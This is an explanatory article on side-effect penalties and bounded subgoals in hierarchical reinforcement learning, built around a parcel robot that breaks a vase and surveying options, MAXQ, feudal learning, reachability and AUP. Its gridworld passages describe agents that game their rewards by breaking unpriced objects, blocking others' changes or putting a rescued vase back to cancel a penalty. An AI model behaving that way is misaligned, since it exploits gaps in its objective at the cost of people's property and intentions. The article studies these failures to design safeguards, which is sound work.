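# Side-effect penalties and bounded subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning for transfer to new domains

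## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a long task into parts and learns a solution to each part that the agent can reuse elsewhere. This reuse makes the approach attractive, but a solution learned in one place may do damage in another. The two main safeguards are side-effect penalties, which reduce the reward when the agent changes its surroundings, and bounded subgoals, which limit how far the agent pursues any one part of the task.

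A robot has to carry a parcel to a desk four squares to its right. A vase stands on the second of those squares, and the row above is empty. The robot can go straight to the desk in 4 moves and break the vase, or it can go up one square, across four and down one, which takes 6 moves and leaves the vase whole. Each move reduces the reward by 1, delivery adds 20, and a robot that stays put gets 0. The short route therefore gives a reward of 20 − 4 = 16, and the detour gives 20 − 6 = 14. Nobody wanted the vase broken, but the reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot breaks it more reliably as training improves its performance on this reward.

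The vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. They argued that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption. Here the gain is 2 points, but a gain of 0.1 would have led to the same choice. The designer could subtract 3 points for a broken vase, which would lower the short route to 13, below the detour. That penalty would not cover a damaged wall or a shorted electrical socket, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could find and penalise every such disruption.

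### How the robot learns to break the vase

Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the parcel example, a state records which of the ten squares the robot occupies and whether the vase is whole. The actions are moving in one of the four directions and the no-op, which means doing nothing for one step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

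The vase is therefore part of the state, and the robot has the information that it broke, but nothing links that information to the reward. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) draw the same distinction in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, using the example of a robot that scratches a wall. The robot may observe the scratch but have no way to know that it is undesirable.

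A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from some moment on, with later rewards reduced by the discount γ, so it equals R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. With γ = 1, the return is 16 for the short route and 14 for the detour. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about 11.1 and 7.1, so discounting doubles the gap. The parcel example uses γ = 1 throughout, as does *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) for an agent that fetches packages with a penalty of 1 per step.

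The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. On the robot's starting square, moving right has a Q-value of 16 and moving up has a Q-value of 14, if the robot acts optimally afterwards. An agent with the right Q-values can choose its actions from them alone, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

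At the outset the agent has neither the Q-values nor the rule that governs the next state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the Q-values from experience. After every move it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward that followed, s′ the next state, and α the learning rate; the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. Suppose that α = 1, that every estimate starts at 0, and that the robot happens to walk the short route four times. The first trip sets the last move's estimate to 20 − 1 = 19. The second trip carries this back one square, 19 − 1 = 18, the third gives 17, and after the fourth the starting square stands at 16. The vase never enters the sum.

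### Subtasks, side effects and domains

A subtask is a part of a larger task with its own start, goal and end. For example, carrying a parcel to a desk could be one subtask of a morning's mail round. A high-level policy, the manager, picks the next desk, and a low-level policy, the worker, makes the moves. The worker learns from its own reward, called the pseudo-reward, and the solution it learns is called an option. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), calls subtasks modular when an agent can reuse a solution without concern for exactly how it solved the subtask. This makes it harder to protect the vase, because a manager that picks "carry to the desk" gets a delivered parcel but no record of what happened on the way.

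A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and that the reward does not account for. The first condition matters because some tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase on the shortest path to a destination with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the agent can reach its destination without breaking the vase and cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible acts would therefore prevent it from making the omelette. The same team also tested agents on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple grid environments. In this puzzle, the shortest path pushes a box into a corner from which the agent cannot recover it, while a slightly longer path avoids this by pushing the box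 aside.

Which remedies can work depends on the kind of side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, frequency, reversibility and avoidability, and by whether they are certain to happen, are observable by the agent, and interfere with the task. Breaking the vase is irreversible but avoidable. It is certain to happen on the short route, the agent can observe it, and it doesn't interfere with the delivery. It is hard to catch at the design stage because the parcel still arrives, so a test that checks only for delivery will pass. Not every side effect is bad, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out that there is no need to avoid one that everyone likes.

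A domain is an environment with its own layout, objects and dynamics. The dynamics are the rules for how actions change the state. *Contextualize Me* (2022) formalizes this with environments that share the same states and actions but may differ in their dynamics, reward and starting states. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use, and it can be small or large. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) separates test environments within the training range from those outside it, and allows no further learning during the test. If the parcel robot trained on floors of low and high friction, a medium-friction floor would be within that range and sheet ice would be outside it.

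Both definitions hold the list of states fixed, which is convenient for experiments but may make the problem look easier than it is. A state that records only a vase cannot represent a fish tank in a new domain. Amodei and colleagues give the standard example of a robot whose strategies for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. In a real case, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. Picking up dirt was a good objective in Asia and elsewhere, but Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this problem emerged only once the machines were in use in Asia.

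### The hope that joins the three ingredients

Subtasks are meant to make behaviour reusable, penalties to protect what the reward leaves out, and bounds to keep the agent from pursuing a subgoal too far. There is some reason to expect the penalty to transfer well to new tasks. Amodei and colleagues suggested that side effects may be more similar across tasks than goals are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture. An agent that learned the penalty separately from the goal could keep the penalty when its goal changed. They did not test this proposal experimentally.

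Bounds on subgoals address a different failure, in which an agent keeps working after its goal is almost certainly met. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines a task as a goal or subgoal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a limited space, time and effort. In its example, an enchanted broomstick must fill a cauldron and gets the maximum score once the cauldron is 90% full. The broomstick can never be quite certain that the cauldron has reached that level, and another bucket always raises the probability a little, so a broomstick that maximises its expected score floods the workshop. A broomstick that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 has no need to keep adding water.

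A bound does not keep the plan from causing side effects, since flooding the workshop also meets the threshold. Bounds therefore cannot replace penalties, and they can even work against them. In the parcel robot example, if the worker is limited to 5 moves, it cannot take the detour and can only deliver the parcel by breaking the vase.

### What "preserving learned behaviour" can mean

Papers on moving an agent to a new domain often refer to keeping what it has learned. This phrase covers at least three different things, and an agent can have one without the others.

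In the plainest sense, a skill transfers if it still works in the new domain. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) tests this by freezing the worker's skills and training a new manager to use them on a further task. The outcome depends heavily on where the skills came from. OPAL, an earlier method that learns skills by imitating recorded behaviour, did well in a simulated maze with two sets of recordings but failed completely with a third, low-quality set. A skill can also be too rigid for its new surroundings. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that meets a stuck door, which opens only with an unusual push and jiggle. The size of the change also matters. The agent in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) plays a card-based game whose developers keep revising it. It worked around a change within hours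 when a single card accounted for the drop in performance, but when 40 cards changed together, it relearned its character about as slowly as it had first learned it.

A skill can still work in a new domain without avoiding the side effects it avoided in training. Suppose that the parcel robot has learned the detour as a fixed sequence (up, across four, down) and moves to a second office where the vase stands in the upper row. It delivers the parcel and earns its 14 points, but breaks the vase. Few papers have measured whether the care taken in training persists in later tasks, but *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) measured something close to this. It trained skills that each aim to change one variable of the state, with a penalty for changing the rest. One of its test environments contains resources to collect and three plants that the agent destroys if it walks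 over them. In the later task, the agent was rewarded for collecting the resources and reaching a corner, and the reward did not include the plants. Agents with the penalised skills still spared the plants, while agents with ordinary skills destroyed plants in collecting the reward.

This result is encouraging but limited. The layout stayed the same when the reward changed between training and test, and the designers had supplied a state variable for every plant. The result supports the claim that an agent can stay careful when its instructions change, but the parcel robot needs more than that in its second office.

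The remaining sense concerns what the agent or anyone else can still do after the agent has finished. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give this as the reason side effects matter, since a later task may call for putting flowers in the vase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add that the designer may have written the wrong reward and may want to correct it, but correcting it won't help if the agent has already wrecked the equipment that the correct task needs. They therefore want an agent to keep its ability to pursue many other goals, in the hope that it can then still pursue the right one.

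Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues extend the concern to other users of the building. Their agent needs a key to fetch a package and must then leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents, some of them barred from certain rooms, will want the key afterwards. With a weight of 1 on the others' needs, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room, where two of the five can get it. With a weight of 5, it chooses a room open to four of them, and with a weight of 25, it walks a long way to the common area, where all five can reach the key. In all three cases, the agent's own skill works equally well and the agent breaks nothing.

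### Lines of work that grew up apart

Research on hierarchy and research on side effects developed largely separately. In an overview of more than a hundred pages, Klissarov and colleagues evaluate hierarchical methods by how they help with exploration, tracing outcomes back to decisions, transfer and interpretability. None of its eleven main chapters is about side effects. Colaço Carr and colleagues observe that earlier work on incomplete objectives had not explored whether learning skills beforehand could reduce the damage these objectives cause. The two fields also use the word "option" differently. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, it means a learned subtask solution, whereas Turner and colleagues write of preserving options in the everyday sense of keeping possibilities open.

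A few studies partly combine these ideas. *Focused Skill Discovery* combines skills with a side-effect penalty, but only in the environments where the skills were learned. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a manager that sets a subgoal every few steps and a worker that pursues it, with a limit on their total combined cost. The cost function is given as part of the problem, so someone must already have decided that breaking a vase counts as a cost. No study seems to have combined reusable subtasks, a general side-effect penalty and bounded subgoals in one agent and then tested it in a new domain. For now, we can only infer how such an agent would behave in the second office from experiments that each lacked some part of this combination.

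## Dividing a task into subtasks

So far the parcel robot has started its job holding the parcel. Suppose now that the parcel lies on the robot's old starting square and the robot starts one square above it. The job then has four subtasks. The robot loses 1 point for lifting the parcel and 1 point for putting it down, the same as for a move, and gains the 20 points when the parcel is on the desk.

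| Subtask | May start when | Ends when | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the parcel | the robot's hands are empty | the robot is on the parcel's square | −1 |
| Lift it | the robot is on the parcel's square | the parcel is in its hands | −1 |
| Carry it | the parcel is in its hands | the robot reaches the desk or drops the parcel | −4 (short route) or −6 (detour) |
| Put it down | the robot is at the desk with the parcel | the parcel is on the desk | −1 + 20 = 19 |

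The three extra actions lower the total for the short route from 16 to 13 and the total for the detour from 14 to 11. Only the carrying subtask puts the vase at risk, so whether it breaks depends on how the designer defines that subtask and what the manager learns about it.

### Options and the manager that picks them

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard definition of an option. An option consists of an initiation set I of states where it may start, a policy π that picks the actions while it runs, and a termination condition β that gives the probability that it stops in each state it reaches. For the carrying option, I contains every state in which the robot holds the parcel, π is the route, and β is 1 at the desk or after a drop and 0 everywhere else. A single action is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so a manager can choose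 between "carry" and "move up" as it would between any two options.

An ordinary Markov decision process has no place for a choice that takes four steps. Sutton and colleagues showed that adding a fixed set of options turns it into a semi-Markov decision process, where choices may last for different numbers of steps. Q-learning then needs only a small change. If option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in state s′, the manager makes a single update:

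Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ].

Here r is the discounted sum of the rewards from all k steps, and the maximum is over the options o′ that can start in s′. The factor γᵏ discounts later rewards according to the number of steps the option took. With γ = 0.9, it is about 0.66 for a four-step option and 0.53 for a six-step one.

In the parcel example, with γ = 1, the manager first learns that putting the parcel down is worth 19. It then learns that carrying the parcel is worth −4 + 19 = 15 if the option takes the short route and −6 + 19 = 13 if it takes the detour. If the two routes were separate options, the manager would pick the short one, which breaks the vase.

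Subtasks help the manager plan and learn faster. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with eight options that each led from a room to one of its hallways. When they planned with single moves, each round of calculation spread correct values one cell outward from the goal. With the hallway options, each round spread them a room at a time, and every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. That test favoured the options because the goal was a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, an agent with only the hallway options could reach it only by chance while moving between hallways. It learned quickly at first, but ended up worse than agents that could also use single moves.

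A manager can interrupt an option before it finishes, by comparing the value of continuing with the value of choosing again and switching when the second is higher. Sutton and colleagues proved that this never lowers the expected return. In a navigation task with seven landmarks, the best policy that went all the way to each landmark took 600 steps. The same policy with interruptions took 474, and the optimum was 425. Interruption could also save the vase by stopping a carrying option one square short of it, but only if the manager's values take the vase into account.

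### MAXQ: the value of a subtask and the value of what remains

In their simplest form, options require a programmer to write a complete policy for each subtask. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) has the agent learn these policies instead. The programmer specifies only when each subtask ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward that rates the states where it can end.

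Dietterich's running example is Taxi, a grid of 25 squares with four marked locations. A passenger waits at one of these locations and wants to go to one of them. The taxi loses 1 point for each action and 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger, and it gains 20 for a delivery. The whole task, Root, uses two subtasks, Get and Put, and both use a third, Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given location.

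MAXQ splits the Q-value of each choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a).

Here i is the parent subtask and a is the action or smaller subtask it calls in state s. V(a, s) is the reward expected while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward expected between the end of a and the end of i. For carrying the parcel by the short route, V is −4 and C is 19, which add up to 15, as before.

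The same split applies at each lower level. Suppose the taxi is one square south of its passenger, whose destination is seven moves from the pick-up point. The first action is to drive north, with V = −1. This completes Navigate, so its C is 0. The pick-up remains to be done in Get, so its C is −1. Seven moves and a put-down then remain in Root before the 20 points are earned, so its C is 20 − 8 = 12. The value of the starting state is therefore −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10, which equals the 20 points minus one for each of the ten actions.

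Dividing the task helps because most of the state is irrelevant to each subtask. Navigate does not depend on the passenger's destination, and Get and Put can both use what is learned for it. Stored in full, the MAXQ values for Taxi fill 14,000 table entries, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning, which has no hierarchy. When the irrelevant parts of the state are left out of each subtask, 632 entries are enough.

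Dietterich then tested a harder version of Taxi, in which the taxi sometimes slips sideways and passengers sometimes change their destination. With the smaller tables, MAXQ reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and flat Q-learning took about twice as long to reach that level. With the full tables, MAXQ was slower than flat learning, so the hierarchy alone saved no time in Taxi. In a larger maze of hallways, the subtasks could ignore almost no information, and MAXQ stored more than three times as many values as flat learning, but it still learned about ten times faster.

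### How an optimal subtask can break the vase

MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy. In such a policy, each subtask's policy maximizes the original reward plus the subtask's own pseudo-reward, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. The two can differ, as Dietterich showed with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors to reach a goal in the next room. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. If the pseudo-reward for leaving is 0 at both doors, the recursively optimal policy sends the robot through the door nearer to it, even where the other door would make the whole trip shorter.

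Replace the doors with the vase. Dietterich's usual recipe gives a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending a subtask at its goal and a large negative number, such as −100, for ending it anywhere else. For the carrying subtask, that means:

- 0 if the robot reaches the desk with the parcel;
- −100 if it drops the parcel on the way.

Suppose someone inspects the office when the parcel is put down and takes 3 points off the overall reward if the vase is broken. The short route then earns 13 − 3 = 10 for the whole job and the detour earns 11, so the hierarchically optimal policy takes the detour. But the 3 points come off in the put-down subtask, when it is too late to save the vase. Within the carrying subtask, the short route scores −4 and the detour −6, so the recursively optimal policy takes the short route and breaks the vase.

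The timing of the penalty matters because a MAXQ subtask learns from the original reward while it runs. If the robot lost the 3 points when the vase broke, the short route would score −7 within the carrying subtask, and the robot would take the detour.

For the two doors, Dietterich proposed setting the pseudo-reward at each door to the value of what comes after it. In the parcel job, the designer would keep 0 for arriving with the vase whole and give −3 for arriving with it broken. The short route then scores −7 and the way round scores −6, so the worker goes round. Dietterich also suggested offering several copies of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-reward, and letting the learning algorithm choose. With a careless and a careful copy of the carrying subtask, the manager would value them at −4 + 16 = 12 and −6 + 19 = 13, and would pick the careful one. Both remedies require the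 designer to have already thought of the vase. An earlier method by Dean and Lin does not require the designer to guess the pseudo-rewards. It solves the whole problem repeatedly and corrects them each time, but this is not always faster than learning without a hierarchy.

Dietterich accepted the weaker form of optimality so that workers could be reused. A worker that leaves a room by the nearest door can use the same policy for any goal because it needs no information about the goal. To always pick the best door, it would have to observe where the goal is, and it would need new values whenever the goal moved. The carrying worker involves the same tradeoff. The easier it is to reuse in another job, the less it can take account of what that job will penalize later.

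### Workers that learn to obey

Feudal learning separates the levels further. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), managers set tasks for sub-managers. The commands initially have no meaning to the sub-managers, which learn only to maximise their own reward under each one. Under reward hiding, one of the method's two key principles, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out a command, whether or not the result serves the level above the manager. The sub-manager can therefore learn to carry out a command even when the manager was wrong to give it. In a simple maze, the hierarchy explored more efficiently than flat Q-learning.

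Under MAXQ, the vase was protected when the penalty came at the moment of breakage, but reward hiding removes that protection. A feudal worker told to reach the desk earns its reward for reaching the desk, while the 3-point penalty for breaking the vase goes to the manager, which can respond only by giving different commands.

Many later systems follow this pattern with a single worker that takes the subgoal as an input, which is called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. In HIRO, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, the manager issues a new subgoal every fixed number of steps, expressed as a desired change in the state. After each step, the worker loses reward in proportion to its remaining distance from the target. The manager earns the task reward. As the worker improves, the same subgoal no longer produces the same behaviour, so the manager's past experience becomes out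 of date. HIRO corrects for this by relabelling old subgoals to fit what the current worker would do. HRAC, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, reduces the number of infeasible subgoals by having the manager choose only those the worker can reach within k steps.

How well such a manager can protect the vase depends on k. Suppose the manager loses 3 points for a broken vase and the worker is rewarded only for reaching each subgoal on time. With k = 3, the manager can divide the six-move detour only by setting the square above the vase as the first subgoal and the desk as the second. The worker has three shortest routes to the first subgoal, one of which (right, right, up) crosses the vase. It also has three shortest routes from there to the desk, one of which starts by stepping down onto the vase. A worker that picks among these routes at random avoids the vase on 4 trips out of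 9. With k = 2, the manager can choose three subgoals so that every shortest route to each one avoids the vase, but it then has three decisions to learn instead of two.

### Where the subtasks come from

A designer who knows the task can write the subtasks by hand. Klissarov and colleagues report that a suitable hierarchy makes learning and planning more efficient, while a poorly matched one can slow learning and in some cases cause very bad exploration. Even small errors in how subtasks are defined can cause problems. In Dietterich's two-room example, it is natural to define the subtask for the second room as ending when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. If both endings count as success, a robot near the door goes back out, the subtask for the first room sends it in again, and this repeats forever. In the hallway maze, the robot would have learned to complete a subtask for leaving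 a hallway by taking one step back into the room it came from, since that was the easiest exit.

*Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) uses a simplified map of the environment, supplied by an expert, instead of a list of subtasks. A planner finds the best path on the map and gives the next point as a subgoal to a single worker, which learns to reach any point. This avoids training a separate policy for every skill, as options would require. In one test task, which is close to the parcel job, an agent must drag one of three objects to a goal, with 107,520 possible arrangements. Across the test tasks, the method needed less experience to learn than earlier hierarchical methods and performed better on new layouts.

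Their worker also earns a bonus for progress on the map, γΦ(x′) − Φ(x), where x and x′ are the states before and after an action and Φ is a state's value on the map. They prove that neither the bonus nor the subgoals change which policy is optimal, so even a very inaccurate map cannot permanently keep the agent from the optimal policy. This guarantee is a drawback for avoiding side effects, because Jewett and Saisubramanian also intend the map to include preferences that the reward leaves out. If only the map marks the vase's square as one to avoid, the marking can guide the agent early in training, but with enough training the agent should return to the short route.

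Agents can also discover subtasks from experience. A common approach is to look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, that an agent must pass through to reach new areas. One early method scores a state by how often it appears in successful attempts and not in failed ones. The score is a product with one factor for each attempt. For a success, the factor is the fraction of the attempt spent in that state, and for a failure, it is 1 minus that fraction. Suppose the parcel robot has twice carried the parcel along the short route, covering five squares each time, and has failed once, after a five-square walk that started at the same place but never came near the vase. The vase's square scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, and the starting square scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The squares in the upper row score 0. With a threshold between 0.032 and 0.04, the method would make the vase's square a subgoal.

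Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one, so discovery is worthwhile mainly for an agent that will reuse its subtasks on many tasks.

Language models and other large pretrained models can avoid some of that cost by drawing on existing knowledge. Klissarov and colleagues divide this work into four groups: rewards based on the similarity of a model's internal representations, feedback from a model on the agent's behaviour, rewards that a model writes as program code, and models that choose actions directly. They rate the last two as aimed most directly at transfer, and the first two at exploration. A model that writes the carrying reward as code might add a term for the vase without a designer having to think of it, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

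### How long a subtask runs and what its worker observes

Longer subtasks mean fewer decisions for the manager but slower reactions when something changes. Designers often limit a worker to H steps so that it cannot run forever. The worker's state must then include a clock, or the termination rule must depend on more than the present state. Basic MAXQ cannot express such a limit because its subtasks end only when the world reaches a certain state. Klissarov and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no clock, in which the option stops with probability 1/H at every step. They note that this gives the same expected duration. With H = 6, a fixed limit leaves exactly enough time for the detour. With a one-in-six chance of stopping after each move, the robot finishes the detour on only about 40% of attempts, against 58% for the short route, so this rule favours the short route, which breaks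 the vase.

The designer must also decide which parts of the state the worker observes. Under Dietterich's main test, a variable can be hidden from a subtask if it does not affect the subtask's rewards and changes independently of the variables that remain visible. In Taxi, the passenger's destination passes this test for Navigate. The vase fails it for the carrying subtask because whether the vase breaks depends on the robot's position. A designer who applies the test would therefore leave the vase visible. If the designer instead hid the vase, reasoning that the worker needs only its own position to find a route, the worker could no longer use a pseudo-reward that distinguishes a whole vase from a broken one.

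Even a visible penalty can be left out of the worker's reward. Dietterich gave his taxi a fuel tank and a 20-point penalty for running out of fuel. He wanted Navigate to ignore the fuel and leave refuelling decisions to Root, but a Navigate subtask that cannot observe the fuel level cannot predict when the penalty will come. He therefore had the programmer split the reward, so that the penalty for each move is assigned to that move and the fuel penalty is assigned to Root. If the designer split the reward for the vase task in the same way, the manager would receive the 3-point penalty even if it were charged at the moment of breakage, and the carrying worker would take the short route again.

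## Choosing a measure of side effects

Each remedy so far has depended on someone putting a price on the vase. A general side-effect penalty has to cover the vase, the wall and the electrical socket without a list of them, so it compares the state of the world with a reference state and charges the agent for the difference. Krakovna and colleagues split the design of such a penalty into two choices. The baseline is the reference state, and the deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference into a number. After each action the agent receives

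r − λ · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s the state after the action, s′ the baseline state at that moment, d the deviation measure, and λ the penalty weight, which sets how much the penalty counts against the task. For the sums below, the parcel robot again starts with the parcel in its hands, so the short route earns 16 and the detour 14. It stays switched on after the delivery.

### Three baselines

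Write I(s) for the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. After t steps, the baseline can be:

- the starting state, s′ = s₀;
- the inaction baseline, s′ = Iᵗ(s₀), the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- the stepwise inaction baseline, s′ = I(sₜ₋₁), the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Nothing in the parcel office moves unless the robot does, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same there, with the robot on its first square and the vase whole. The stepwise baseline is the state just before the robot's latest move. When the robot steps onto the vase, this baseline has the robot one square back and the vase whole. One move later, the vase is broken in the baseline too, so the robot receives no further penalty for breaking it.

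Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline depends on an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that someone has already arranged things well. One who uses inaction assumes that other processes will arrange them well if the agent stays out of the way, and one who uses stepwise inaction also assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people in an office would.

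### Three deviation measures

The simplest measure asks how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps that the agent needs to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where the maximum is over policies and E is the expected value. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by the factor γ for every step, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The unreachability measure is then

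d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter and the penalty covers only changes the agent cannot reverse. With γ = 0.99, there is also a small penalty for reversible changes. With the starting state as the baseline, a robot that has taken the detour and is six moves from its starting square receives a penalty of 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 0.06, compared with the full penalty of 1 for breaking the vase.

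Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. The formula gives the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline and ignores any gains. If half of all states have an intact vase, breaking it puts half of them out of reach for good, so with γ = 1 it costs 0.5. (The exact share in the parcel office is 9 states out of 19, because the robot cannot stand on the vase's square while the vase is whole.)

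The third measure replaces states with goals. The attainable utility of a state is the most reward an agent could collect from there under a given reward function. The designer picks n auxiliary reward functions, which the agent does not try to maximise and which serve only as gauges, and the measure is

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where Vᵢ(s) is the attainable utility of s under the i-th function. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) joins this measure to the stepwise inaction baseline. In the form given by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the agent's reward for action a in state s is

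r(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|.

Suppose there is one auxiliary reward function, for which the robot's attainable utility is 10 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. Stepping onto the vase then incurs a penalty of 10λ and the detour incurs none, so the robot prefers the detour when λ exceeds 0.2. The original version of AUP divides the penalty by the total attainable utility under the no-op, which is 10 here, so the penalty becomes λ. This division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

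For the whole trip, with γ = 1 and before multiplying by λ, the charges are:

| Deviation measure | Short route, starting-state or inaction baseline | Short route, stepwise inaction baseline | Detour, any baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attainable utility | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The first column is three times the second because the robot breaks the vase on its second move and is penalized for it again on the third and fourth.

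AUP does not need an auxiliary reward written specifically for the vase, which would seem to bring back the hand-written list of penalties. Turner and colleagues generated auxiliary reward functions by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and found that five were enough. In the parcel office, about half of all such functions give their highest reward to a state in which the vase is intact, and breaking the vase lowers the attainable utility for each of those functions.

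Relative reachability and attainable utility are both weighted sums of differences in value between the baseline and the current state. They differ in whether that value is the reachability of states or the reward attainable under various reward functions, and in whether they penalize increases as well as decreases. A designer can combine these features freely.

### What a poor choice leads the agent to do

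All the combinations above protect the vase in an office where nothing but the agent moves. They lead to different behavior when other things move or when the task itself requires lasting changes. Researchers show this in gridworlds modelled on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the agent learns from a reward but the experimenters judge it by a separate performance score that it never observes.

Interference means stopping changes that the agent isn't responsible for. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, one square per action. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. An agent with a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability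 or attainable utility is penalized for that loss, so it takes the sushi off the belt.

Offsetting is when an agent undoes its own effects, including the one the task was meant to achieve. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. In the inaction baseline, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. The penalty for differing from that baseline therefore continues after the agent rescues the vase, and the agent can stop it by collecting the 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt.

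The remaining fault is in the deviation measure. Unreachability has a maximum of 1, so an action that breaks a hundred vases is penalized no more than one that breaks a single vase. The box puzzle described earlier tests for this. An agent that pushes the box aside can push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. Both routes receive the full penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter one, which wedges the box in a corner.

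| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi (interference) | Vase on belt (offsetting) | Box (size of damage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass only with γ = 1 | fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass only with γ = 1 and gains free | pass |
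| Inaction | Attainable utility | pass | fail, or unreliable with gains free | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

Unreachability passes in the top row only by accident. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach, the penalty is always 1, and the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. With γ = 1, the inaction baseline can pass the belt test because lifting the vase is reversible and incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset.

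These passes somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For every penalty in every environment, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance score. A pass therefore means that at least one weight works in that environment, but a designer facing a new environment has no such score for choosing the weight. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen after a no-op.

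Relative reachability reflects the size of damage better than unreachability, but its total penalty is also capped. If an office has several vases that can break independently, each breakage halves the number of states still in reach. Under stepwise inaction with γ = 1, the penalty is 1/2 for the first vase, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third, so it shrinks with each vase the robot breaks. Attainable utility with one auxiliary reward per vase gives the same penalty for each.

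### Gains, off switches and delayed damage

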